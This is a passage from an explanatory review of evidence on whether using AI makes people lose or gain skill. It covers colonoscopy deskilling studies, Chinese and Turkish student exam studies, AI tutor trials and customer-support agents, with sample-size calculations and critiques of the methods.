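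If a few writers have a large influence, the averages vary a lot and the standard error grows. In a study lasting months, researchers should remove all of a person's texts together, since someone's January story is likely to resemble their June story. If whole clinics or classes share a schedule, researchers should leave out one clinic or class at a time.

### A two-year study

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether AI makes doctors worse at finding growths without it. Doctors who have never used the AI find at least one in 30% of examinations, and the hospitals want to be able to detect a fall to 25%. If every examination were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

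*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

Examinations by the same doctor are not independent, however, because some doctors find more growths than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one doctor's results are than results from different doctors. If each doctor does *m* examinations, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many examinations as it would if they were independent. With 100 examinations per doctor and a ρ of 0.02, it needs about 3 times as many (1 + 99 × 0.02), so each group needs about 3,700 examinations by 38 doctors.

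More examinations per doctor help only up to a point:

| Examinations per doctor | Doctors needed per group |
|---|---|
| 25 | 74 |
| 100 | 38 |
| 400 | 29 |
| Unlimited | 25 |

If one in five doctors is likely to drop out, the hospitals should recruit 48 per group to finish with 38. They could then use a simpler version of the double wedge:

| Group | Months 1–12 | Months 13–21 | Months 22–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
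| Never assisted | – | – | – |
| Stop after 12 months | AI | – | – |
| Stop after 21 months | AI | AI | – |
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI |
| Start after 12 months | – | AI | AI |
| Start after 21 months | – | – | AI |

This takes 288 doctors. Hospitals that cared only about the skilling effect could run just the top three groups, with 144 doctors. If doctors in the same clinic were likely to influence each other, the hospitals would have to randomize clinics instead of individual doctors. If each clinic had 10 doctors, and the results of doctors in the same clinic correlated at 0.01, each group would need about 15 clinics, or 150 doctors, four times as many as before.

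With 38 doctors per group, the difference between two groups will still have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If doctors who stopped using AI found growths in 29% of examinations, and doctors who never used it found them in 30%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.5. Trattner warns against reading a result like this as proof that AI does no harm. The hospitals should decide in advance the largest loss they would ignore, and conclude that skill has survived only if the range excludes any larger loss.

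To measure unique knowledge, all the doctors could also watch the same recorded examinations without AI at the start, after a year and at the end. The recordings should include many growths that one unchanged version of the AI missed. They need to be varied, because researchers can't learn much about how doctors would do on other recordings by having more doctors watch the same 20.

Doctors who lose the AI need repeated tests, because a single poor result could mean either that they are out of practice and will recover within a week or that they have to relearn the skill over months. In this study, the hospitals could test them on their first day without AI and then compare their detection rate every three months with that of doctors who never used it. The first-day test matters because doctors start practising again as soon as the AI is gone, so an average over three months would miss a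 brief loss.

The tests provide practice too, as Heydari points out, and could speed up the recovery they are meant to measure. The hospitals could give half the doctors fewer tests and see whether they recover more slowly. They could also offer refresher training to a randomly chosen half. If the training closed the gap, that would be stronger evidence that the doctors had lacked practice.

The group that stops after 12 months has a year to recover before the study ends at month 24, but the group that stops after 21 months has only three months. If the first group is back at 30% by the end and the second is still at 26%, longer use may have done more harm, or the second group may need more time. To give both groups a year to recover, the hospitals would have to keep testing until month 33.

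## Colonoscopy: doctors tested before and after using AI

The studies of AI in colonoscopy are simpler than that two-year plan, but they are the main clinical evidence on how well doctors work without AI after months of using it.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while searching the lining for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Detection software draws a box around anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to look behind folds.

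The adenoma detection rate, the usual measure of how well doctors search, is the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because finding one of a patient's four adenomas counts the same as finding all four. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites randomized trials in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. But no randomized trial has yet shown that the AI reduces cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

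### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of another trial. The date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it. The researchers compared unassisted procedures from roughly the three months before the clinics introduced AI with those from the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures with the AI in place. All 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

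Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 procedures done without it (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

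The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. Non-screening colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had the examination.

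On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. This difference could be due to chance, but a change in the patients could also explain why the rate was lower both with and without the AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have become worse at searching, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that unassisted doctors in randomized trials may also have become worse at searching, making the AI look more useful than it is.

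The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. It is hard to see why AI would harm women's skills so much more. Their earlier rate may have been unusually high by chance, in which case some of the fall would have happened without AI. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest.

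*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that other measures of detection did not decline significantly. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas found per procedure fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall was nearly the same proportionally as the fall in the detection rate, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out a change of nearly half in either direction.

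If AI caused the fall, it did so quickly. The doctors averaged only about 39 assisted procedures each in the period analysed, on top of any they did while getting used to the software. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the software to draw a box. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like after decades of finding them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether they had begun to hurry.

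The journal published several replies in December 2025. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that while software was looking for polyps, the doctors might have shifted their effort to exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. This would be harmless while the AI was on, but the doctors would still have to spot polyps themselves when it was off. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, were more worried about serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see. The Polish detection rate did not count most of these, so it could have missed an even larger loss.

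A comment published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. In their reply to the letters, the researchers described their work more cautiously, as a way of generating hypotheses.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

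The trial measured how often doctors found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. The doctors estimated a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument, so the result depends partly on their judgement.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
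| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Finding counted | Any adenoma | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| With AI on | 25.3% of 734 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 39.5% of 651 |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Odds ratio, after vs before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

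The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% among the less experienced doctors mostly reflects a change in who did the procedures, rather than learning. Three of the seven, who had started with low detection rates, did only 56 procedures between them in the last phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of their procedures before the AI and 38.8% after it. The odds ratio of 1.03 shows almost no change because it accounts for which doctor did each procedure.

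The odds ratio is not adjusted for differences between the patients. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics only when an unadjusted comparison showed some sign of an effect, and the comparisons between the first and last phases showed none. Among patients of the less experienced doctors, the median age rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last. In the same data, the odds of finding a polyp rose by 18% for every five years of age. Adjusting for age could therefore lower the odds ratio below 1, though probably not far enough to establish a loss of skill.

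### Whether the Norwegian trial was large enough

Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The usual formula gives a different number:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 1,370

This is about twice 688, so the planned sample size was large enough only if both groups were pooled. An analysis of one group alone would have had roughly a 50% chance of detecting the change.

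The trial ended up larger than planned, but the increase was uneven. It had about a 70% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points between the first and last phases for the experienced doctors, and about a 45% chance for the others. These figures are optimistic because they treat every procedure as independent. The trial would have had about a 95% chance of detecting a 31% fall in the experienced doctors' odds, which would have been as large as the Polish fall.

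The Norwegian result is therefore good evidence against a loss of that size among experienced doctors, but weak evidence against a smaller one. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

### Why the results might differ

The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps the Polish interval. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

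The amount of AI use doesn't explain the difference. The experienced Norwegians averaged 181 assisted procedures each, several times as many as the Poles. However, they may have mostly ignored the AI. They found slightly fewer polyps with it on than before, and some doctors in the trial found its sound disturbing. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes gets as much practice at searching as one who works without them. Experienced doctors elsewhere do seem to benefit from AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals in which AI improved detection regardless of the doctor's skill. The six Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so their result may not apply to doctors who rely on it more.

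The less experienced Norwegian doctors are more informative in this respect because the AI clearly changed what they found. Their detection rate dropped back once the AI was removed, so they had apparently learned little from its boxes that they could use alone, but the rate did not fall detectably below where it started. Unfortunately, this group also had the fewest procedures in the last phase.

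Timing could also matter. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The Norwegians had stopped using it entirely, and the experienced doctors' procedures in the last phase came, on average, about four months after their procedures with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. A temporary loss would fit a change in attention better than a loss of knowledge. But nobody has reported testing the Polish doctors again after they stopped using AI, and the Norwegian averages could hide worse performance in the first week.

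The two studies also counted different things. AI mostly helps doctors find small polyps, so doctors who use it might get worse at finding small polyps on their own. The Norwegian study's measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss such a loss. The Polish study's measure included small adenomas, but these are less likely than large ones to become dangerous.

Neither study had a randomly assigned group of doctors who never used AI, so neither measured the skilling effect. In Poland, such a group would have shown whether detection fell that winter even among doctors without AI. In Norway, it would have shown how much the less experienced doctors would have improved without AI. On average, their procedures in the last phase took place 17 months after those in the first, so they may have missed some learning even if their scores did not change.

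### Three years of alternating at a Japanese hospital

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors used it for only some patients, much as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

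Unassisted detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before using AI got better at finding them without it, while those with lower rates showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that alternating between working with and without AI inevitably makes doctors worse at finding adenomas. But all the doctors had access to AI, and improvement from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a modest loss.

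In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and only 16 in those examined with it, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI should have made little difference to finding them. They thought it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching had not accounted for. This is reasonable, but it also makes their main finding less certain, because unnoticed changes in the patients could have kept the unassisted detection rate up.

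### Doctors who learned with AI

The clearest colonoscopy study of trainees found the opposite of never-skilling, the main worry for this group. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All had done at least 500 supervised procedures. The comparison covered each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

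The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They also found sessile polyps, which lie flat against the lining, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others. Their examinations appeared to last about a minute longer, although more than a third of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

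The published confidence interval for the gap in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is far too narrow because it treats the 6,000 patients as independent, when only six doctors examined them. If the results of one doctor's patients correlate at 0.02, as in the two-year study described earlier, each group of 3,000 patients provides about as much information as 143 independent patients. The margin of error is then about 11 points, twice the gap. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random either, so the AI group could have included better or more careful doctors.

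The finding does agree with the Chinese experiments described earlier, in which novices who trained with AI later diagnosed lung cancer more accurately without it. Those experiments had far more participants and are much stronger evidence that AI can teach. But learning to read a CT scan differs from learning to search a moving video, and the less experienced Norwegians, who were past the basics, did not show a similar gain.

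AI can also help doctors judge what kind of polyp they have found. In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) followed 30 doctors in Montreal over four years and checked 2,855 of their judgements against laboratory results. With AI, the odds of a correct judgement rose by 3.4% a month. Without it, they rose by 1.1% a month, which could be due to chance. This mainly shows improvement while the AI was on. The researchers interpret it as support for upskilling, but the doctors may have become better at using the software without becoming better at judging polyps alone.

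### Little evidence from other specialties

Radiologists have used detection software for years, but studies of their skills often don't test them without it afterwards. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight trainees scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with its scores always visible. AI reduced their errors and raised a measure of agreement between their scores from 0.67 to 0.81. But the trainees did not work without AI afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether their own skill rose or fell.

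*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a randomized trial that measured learning directly in 12 trainees who were learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. This would be evidence of upskilling if the trainees took the final test without the software, but the groups were so small that the trial would still need repeating.

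*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. Sánchez searched the medical literature in the summer of 2026 and appraised nine main studies of AI and doctors' reasoning, on subjects from mammography to sepsis prediction. Only the Polish colonoscopy study measured how doctors performed without AI after they had been using it. Sánchez chose the studies by judgement and did not attempt a complete count, so other such studies may exist, including in pathology, which none of the nine covered.

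## School and university students over months and years

Researchers have rarely tested how doctors perform without AI after they have used it for months, but schools regularly give students closed-book exams. The results can show what students can do alone after a long period of using AI for homework. The largest study of this kind reports very large losses, while several trials of AI tutors found no harm or a gain. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether students still did the work themselves, but the largest study also has some puzzling data.

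### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in one county in central China. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. The researchers combined the answers with results from monthly closed-book exams in up to nine subjects and with records from the digital platform where students collected and handed in their weekly homework.

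Score differences are given as percentages of the average score among students who were not yet using AI. Six to ten months after students started using it, their homework scores were 18% higher, and an assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. This loss took about six months to develop, so the average loss over all the months since students started was smaller, at 13%.

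Students in the county also take two high-stakes entrance exams, the Zhongkao for senior high school and the Gaokao for university. In 2025, AI users scored 5% to 7% lower on these exams than non-users. The study's headline losses, 24% on the Zhongkao and 18% on the Gaokao, apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. The exams cover several years of work, so someone who starts using AI in the final term has already learned most of it.

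The monthly exam losses were 9% in Chinese, 17% in English, about 22% in science and mathematics, and 27% in the social sciences. Younger students lost more than older ones (24% against 17%), and students who had been in the top third before using AI lost more than those in the bottom third (24% against 16%).

### Comparing changes instead of scores

Students who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so a single comparison of their exam scores could mislead. Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's scores change, as in the earlier example of the trainee radiologist. Suppose students who start using AI in January average 100 in December and 82 in June. Students who never use it go from 100 to 102, perhaps because the June exam is easier. Then:

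effect = (82 − 100) − (102 − 100) = −20

The second bracket is the change AI users would presumably have seen without AI. If that is right, the result is the skilling effect, because nobody has AI in a closed-book exam.

Students started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each month's starters only with students who had not used AI by June 2025, then averaged the results. A simpler regression also compares new users with earlier users, whose scores may still be falling, and this can hide some of the harm. In this study, the simpler regression gave an average loss of 10% instead of 13%.

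The method works only if both groups' exam averages would have changed in parallel without AI. Before the AI users started, the two averages differed by only about 0.2% and moved together, and the groups had similar family backgrounds. But these similarities can't rule out that something else happened to students around the time they started using AI.

Gabriel Demombynes raises this objection in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China, many parents move away for work and leave their children behind, and those children tend to do worse at school. If some of them also turned to AI when their parents left, the effect of their parents' absence would look like an effect of AI.

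Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events can't explain a fall this large. Only five students who weren't using AI had a drop of more than 20% over six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most students with serious problems at home would have been non-users, and their scores should have dropped similarly if those problems were the cause. Demombynes accepts that other events probably played only a minor part, though he thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

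The students who never used AI shared classes with students who did, so AI could have affected them indirectly. For example, teachers might have set easier exams as results got worse. The researchers therefore looked at exams that were the same in every school in the county, and found a loss of about 23%. Non-users also did no better or worse in classes where more students used AI.

### The size of the loss and the dates

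The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student down to about the 8th percentile. Demombynes compares the fall with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. In his newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming called a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations "massive" for Mindspark, an Indian learning program that students used for 18 months.

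Strömberg and colleagues attribute the large figure partly to averaging each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. Averaging evens out some of a student's highs and lows in single subjects, so students' scores differ less from one another and the same loss equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations.

The researchers say that averaging roughly halved the standard deviation. By the formula used earlier for the average of a crowd, averaging eight subjects would do this only if students' scores in any two of them correlated at about 0.14. That is surprisingly low, because students who do well in one subject usually do well in others. If the correlation were 0.6, the same 20% loss would be just under 0.9 standard deviations. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the loss than the standard deviations, but the low correlation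 is also a reason to check the exam records.

The starting dates are a bigger problem. Students had to remember when they first used AI. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered their accounts, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that mistakes in these dates would not change the main result. If students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, which did not happen. If the dates were too early, the loss would have appeared more slowly but reached the same size.

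However, some of the reported dates are hard to believe. The study's estimates for early 2023 come from students who said they had started using AI five months earlier, in the autumn of 2022. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and students in mainland China needed a way around the ban to use it. These students' exam scores had apparently fallen by about 25% by early 2023, the largest loss at any point in the study. If they started later than they said, the fall came too soon for AI to have caused all of it.

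The same problem affects the main entrance exam results. Students who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, when few of their classmates used it. Doubao, one of the most popular AI tools in the survey, did not launch until August 2023. The problem affects the 20% loss in monthly exams less, because many of the students included in that result started later, when capable Chinese chatbots were easy to get.

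At least one other variable, family income, also looks unreliable. The enrolment records put about half of the families below 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month, in a county whose economic output is nearly $6,000 per person a year. In the podcast episode *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) added that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. Establishing how large the losses are would take a second study, with starting dates from the AI companies' own records.

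### Students who still spent time on their homework

The exam losses occurred mainly among students who finished their homework unusually fast. Almost no students without AI finished an assignment in less than 50 minutes, but 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months did, and half finished in less than 45. They scored about as high on homework as an AI would on similar questions, but very low on exams. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that these students were outsourcing at least part of their homework.

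The other users spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment, about as long as students without AI. They scored higher on homework than non-users who took equally long, which suggests that they did use AI for it, but the two groups had similar exam scores. The users' exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the best students.

This is encouraging, but the researchers warn that the relationship may not be causal, so other students might not do as well if they slowed down. Students who take their time may have stricter parents or know better how to learn from an AI. They may also use it less. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week had an exam loss of 5%, compared with 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

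Lost homework time also seems too small to explain the whole effect. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of total study time, while their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that answering questions teaches more than other kinds of study, and that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks too. Students who skip the practice may also get less out of the next lesson, which would explain why the loss grows for months.

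Teachers and parents may not notice the problem, because good homework no longer means that a student understands the subject. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the highest scores tended to do worst in exams. A teacher who teaches only one subject may not find a drop in a student's score unusual, since single-subject scores often vary that much.

The estimated loss five months after starting to use AI shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. It shrank in much the same way among students who said they had started in October 2022, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a change in who was using AI. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may have adapted. But the early figures rely on the least believable starting dates, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The overall loss across the county still grew because more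 students were using AI. The researchers estimate that AI had lowered the average exam score across all students by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% by June 2025.

### A chatbot and a guided tutor in Turkey

A randomized experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results. Some students practised mathematics with a chatbot that could supply answers, some with a tutor that encouraged them to work on the problem themselves, and the rest without AI. They then took an exam alone:

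| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Judging by practice scores alone, a school would have concluded that both tools were teaching students a great deal. The guided tutor avoided the harm, but students who solved far more problems with it did not do significantly better alone. It therefore protected what they would have learned anyway. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the students who did worse in the exam also didn't realise they had learned less.

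The 17% loss in the Turkish experiment is close to the 20% in the Chinese study, but it appeared within a single 90-minute session. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the Turkish chatbot was programmed with the questions, so students could get answers immediately. The Chinese students had to work out how to use general-purpose tools. The similarity may also be a coincidence, since the Turkish experiment tested one lesson's worth of mathematics and the Chinese study followed every subject for months. But the Turkish result shows that easy access to answers can cause a loss, regardless of the problems with the Chinese study's dates.

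### Word problems after ChatGPT

Data from an American learning platform suggest the same, without relying on students' own reports of their AI use. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

The study compared word problems with graph problems. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot and get an answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to hand over because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. The comparison works like the Chinese one, but with types of problem in place of groups of students. If students had simply become faster or less patient, they should have sped up on both types.

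In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college and 31% in high school. It fell by only 9% in middle school and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds, who probably had less freedom to use AI. On a related college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

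To find out whether students were learning less, the researchers looked at questions that the placement test assigns at random. When students were supervised, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to a graph problem over the same eleven quarters. For a question that 70% of students used to get right, that would be a drop to about 64%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 44% fall in the odds to a 2% fall.

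In unsupervised tests, by contrast, the odds of a right answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain these opposite changes. The rise is good evidence that students use AI in unsupervised tests, but the fall in supervised tests could still have another cause. The supervised data start in mid-2020, and students who took the test in later years had been younger when the pandemic closed their schools. If they missed more teaching on word problems than on graphs, their results on word problems would have got worse even without AI. The researchers also had no record of which students used AI, so they couldn't check whether the heaviest users forgot the most.

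On the other hand, newer AI systems can read a graph from a screenshot. If students had begun to use AI for graph problems as well, the comparison would underestimate the harm.

### When the AI is a tutor

AI can also teach well. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor on 194 students in a Harvard physics course. The teaching team wrote instructions for each lesson so that the AI would behave like an experienced teacher (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024). Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in a class built around group work, in random order. Students learned roughly twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*, 2026). But they took a test straight after each lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered at the end of the course.

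Oreopoulos and Low also describe a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where students used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, twice a week. Their scores grew by about 0.36 standard deviations more than those of other students. In both trials, students had scheduled time to use an AI designed to teach. The Chinese students could have used similar tutoring tools, often for free, but mostly chose chatbots that gave quick answers.

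In their own trial, Oreopoulos and Low studied a good tutor over a longer period of two school years. They randomly chose grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. The students could also ask for help from Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades had their usual extra lessons, some with practice software that had no AI tutor.

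The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Some students left the sessions as they improved, and the estimated gain for a student who took part for a full year was 0.14 standard deviations. Sal Khan, the site's founder, emphasised the larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. However, that figure measures the effect of the whole program, and Oreopoulos and Low found that practice on the same site without AI would be expected to produce similar gains.

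The AI may have added little because students seldom used it. Although 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days. Students usually didn't ask for help when they made mistakes in an exercise session, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

A tutor that withholds answers asks for more effort than an ordinary chatbot, so the students who would benefit from it may ignore it or get the answer elsewhere. In Tennessee, students used the tutor in supervised sessions at school, so the trial can't show whether they would have chosen it over a chatbot at home. In a smaller experiment in one class, the same researchers required some students to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but the gain on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

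Ordinary chatbots don't always cause detectable harm either. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield compared a class of 29 students, who could use tools such as ChatGPT with guidance, with a class of 28 who could not. They found no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. With so few students, the margin of error would be about half a standard deviation, so the comparison could have missed a small or moderate effect. The students with AI reported getting into the habit of editing its answers and catching its mistakes, which may have protected their learning.

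### Why this says less about experts

The harm in these studies is mostly never-skilling, because students use homework to learn things they don't yet know. The Chinese entrance exams support this interpretation. Among students who had only recently started using AI, scores fell much less on the entrance exams than on the monthly exams, which test recent lessons. If AI had quickly made students forget what they already knew, their entrance exam scores should have fallen quickly too.

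The losses of students who had used AI for two years are harder to explain by missed learning alone. Some of them had learned up to a third of the three-year junior high course before they started, so missed learning might be expected to lower their Zhongkao scores by about two thirds as much as their monthly exam scores. Their loss in the Zhongkao was slightly larger, at 24% against 21% in the monthly exams. They may also have forgotten some of the earlier material for lack of practice, which would be deskilling. Zhongkao questions often combine several topics, so a gap in one could also lose them marks on others. Or the estimate may be too high, given the doubtful starting dates. To find out, researchers would have to retest students on material they had mastered before they first used AI.

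A student who has AI do algebra homework in the week the class learns algebra misses the practice that builds the skill. An accountant with 20 years' experience has already done that kind of practice and needs only enough to maintain the skill. The larger losses among the best Chinese students don't show that experts are at risk, because those students were also learning new material every month.

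Experts can still lose skills, and Sina Rismanchian, who led the ALEKS study, believes he did. He told the reporter Jill Barshay that after using ChatGPT for several months to polish the English in his papers, he found he could no longer write well himself. He stopped using it for writing but still uses it to code. This is one person's impression, and English is not his first language, so he may still have been learning to write in it when he started using ChatGPT.

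The student results apply more directly to experts who are learning something new. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial already knew how to code, but those with AI help learned less about a library they had never used. A doctor learning a new procedure or an accountant studying a new tax law could miss the same kind of practice, even if they kept their older skills.

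## Office work, fact-checking and Go: adults who used AI for weeks to years

Outside schools and hospitals, the evidence is mixed on how well adults work without AI after using it. Customer-support agents and professional Go players got better at working unaided. Consultants and people learning to spot fake news gained no lasting skill, and a group of accountants found that they had forgotten how to do part of their job.

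### Gains that survived an outage

The best evidence of a gain in office work comes from a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which Tsipursky describes. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. The agents could use or ignore the suggestions. On average, they resolved 15% more problems per hour with the AI. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth did not improve.

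These figures describe work with the AI on, but it sometimes crashed for a few minutes to a few hours, and the agents then had to answer customers alone. In crashes a month after they started using the AI, they finished chats little faster than before they had it, but in crashes after three months they were clearly faster. The data also included agents who had never had the AI, so the researchers could allow for ordinary improvement with experience, which the colonoscopy studies could not do.

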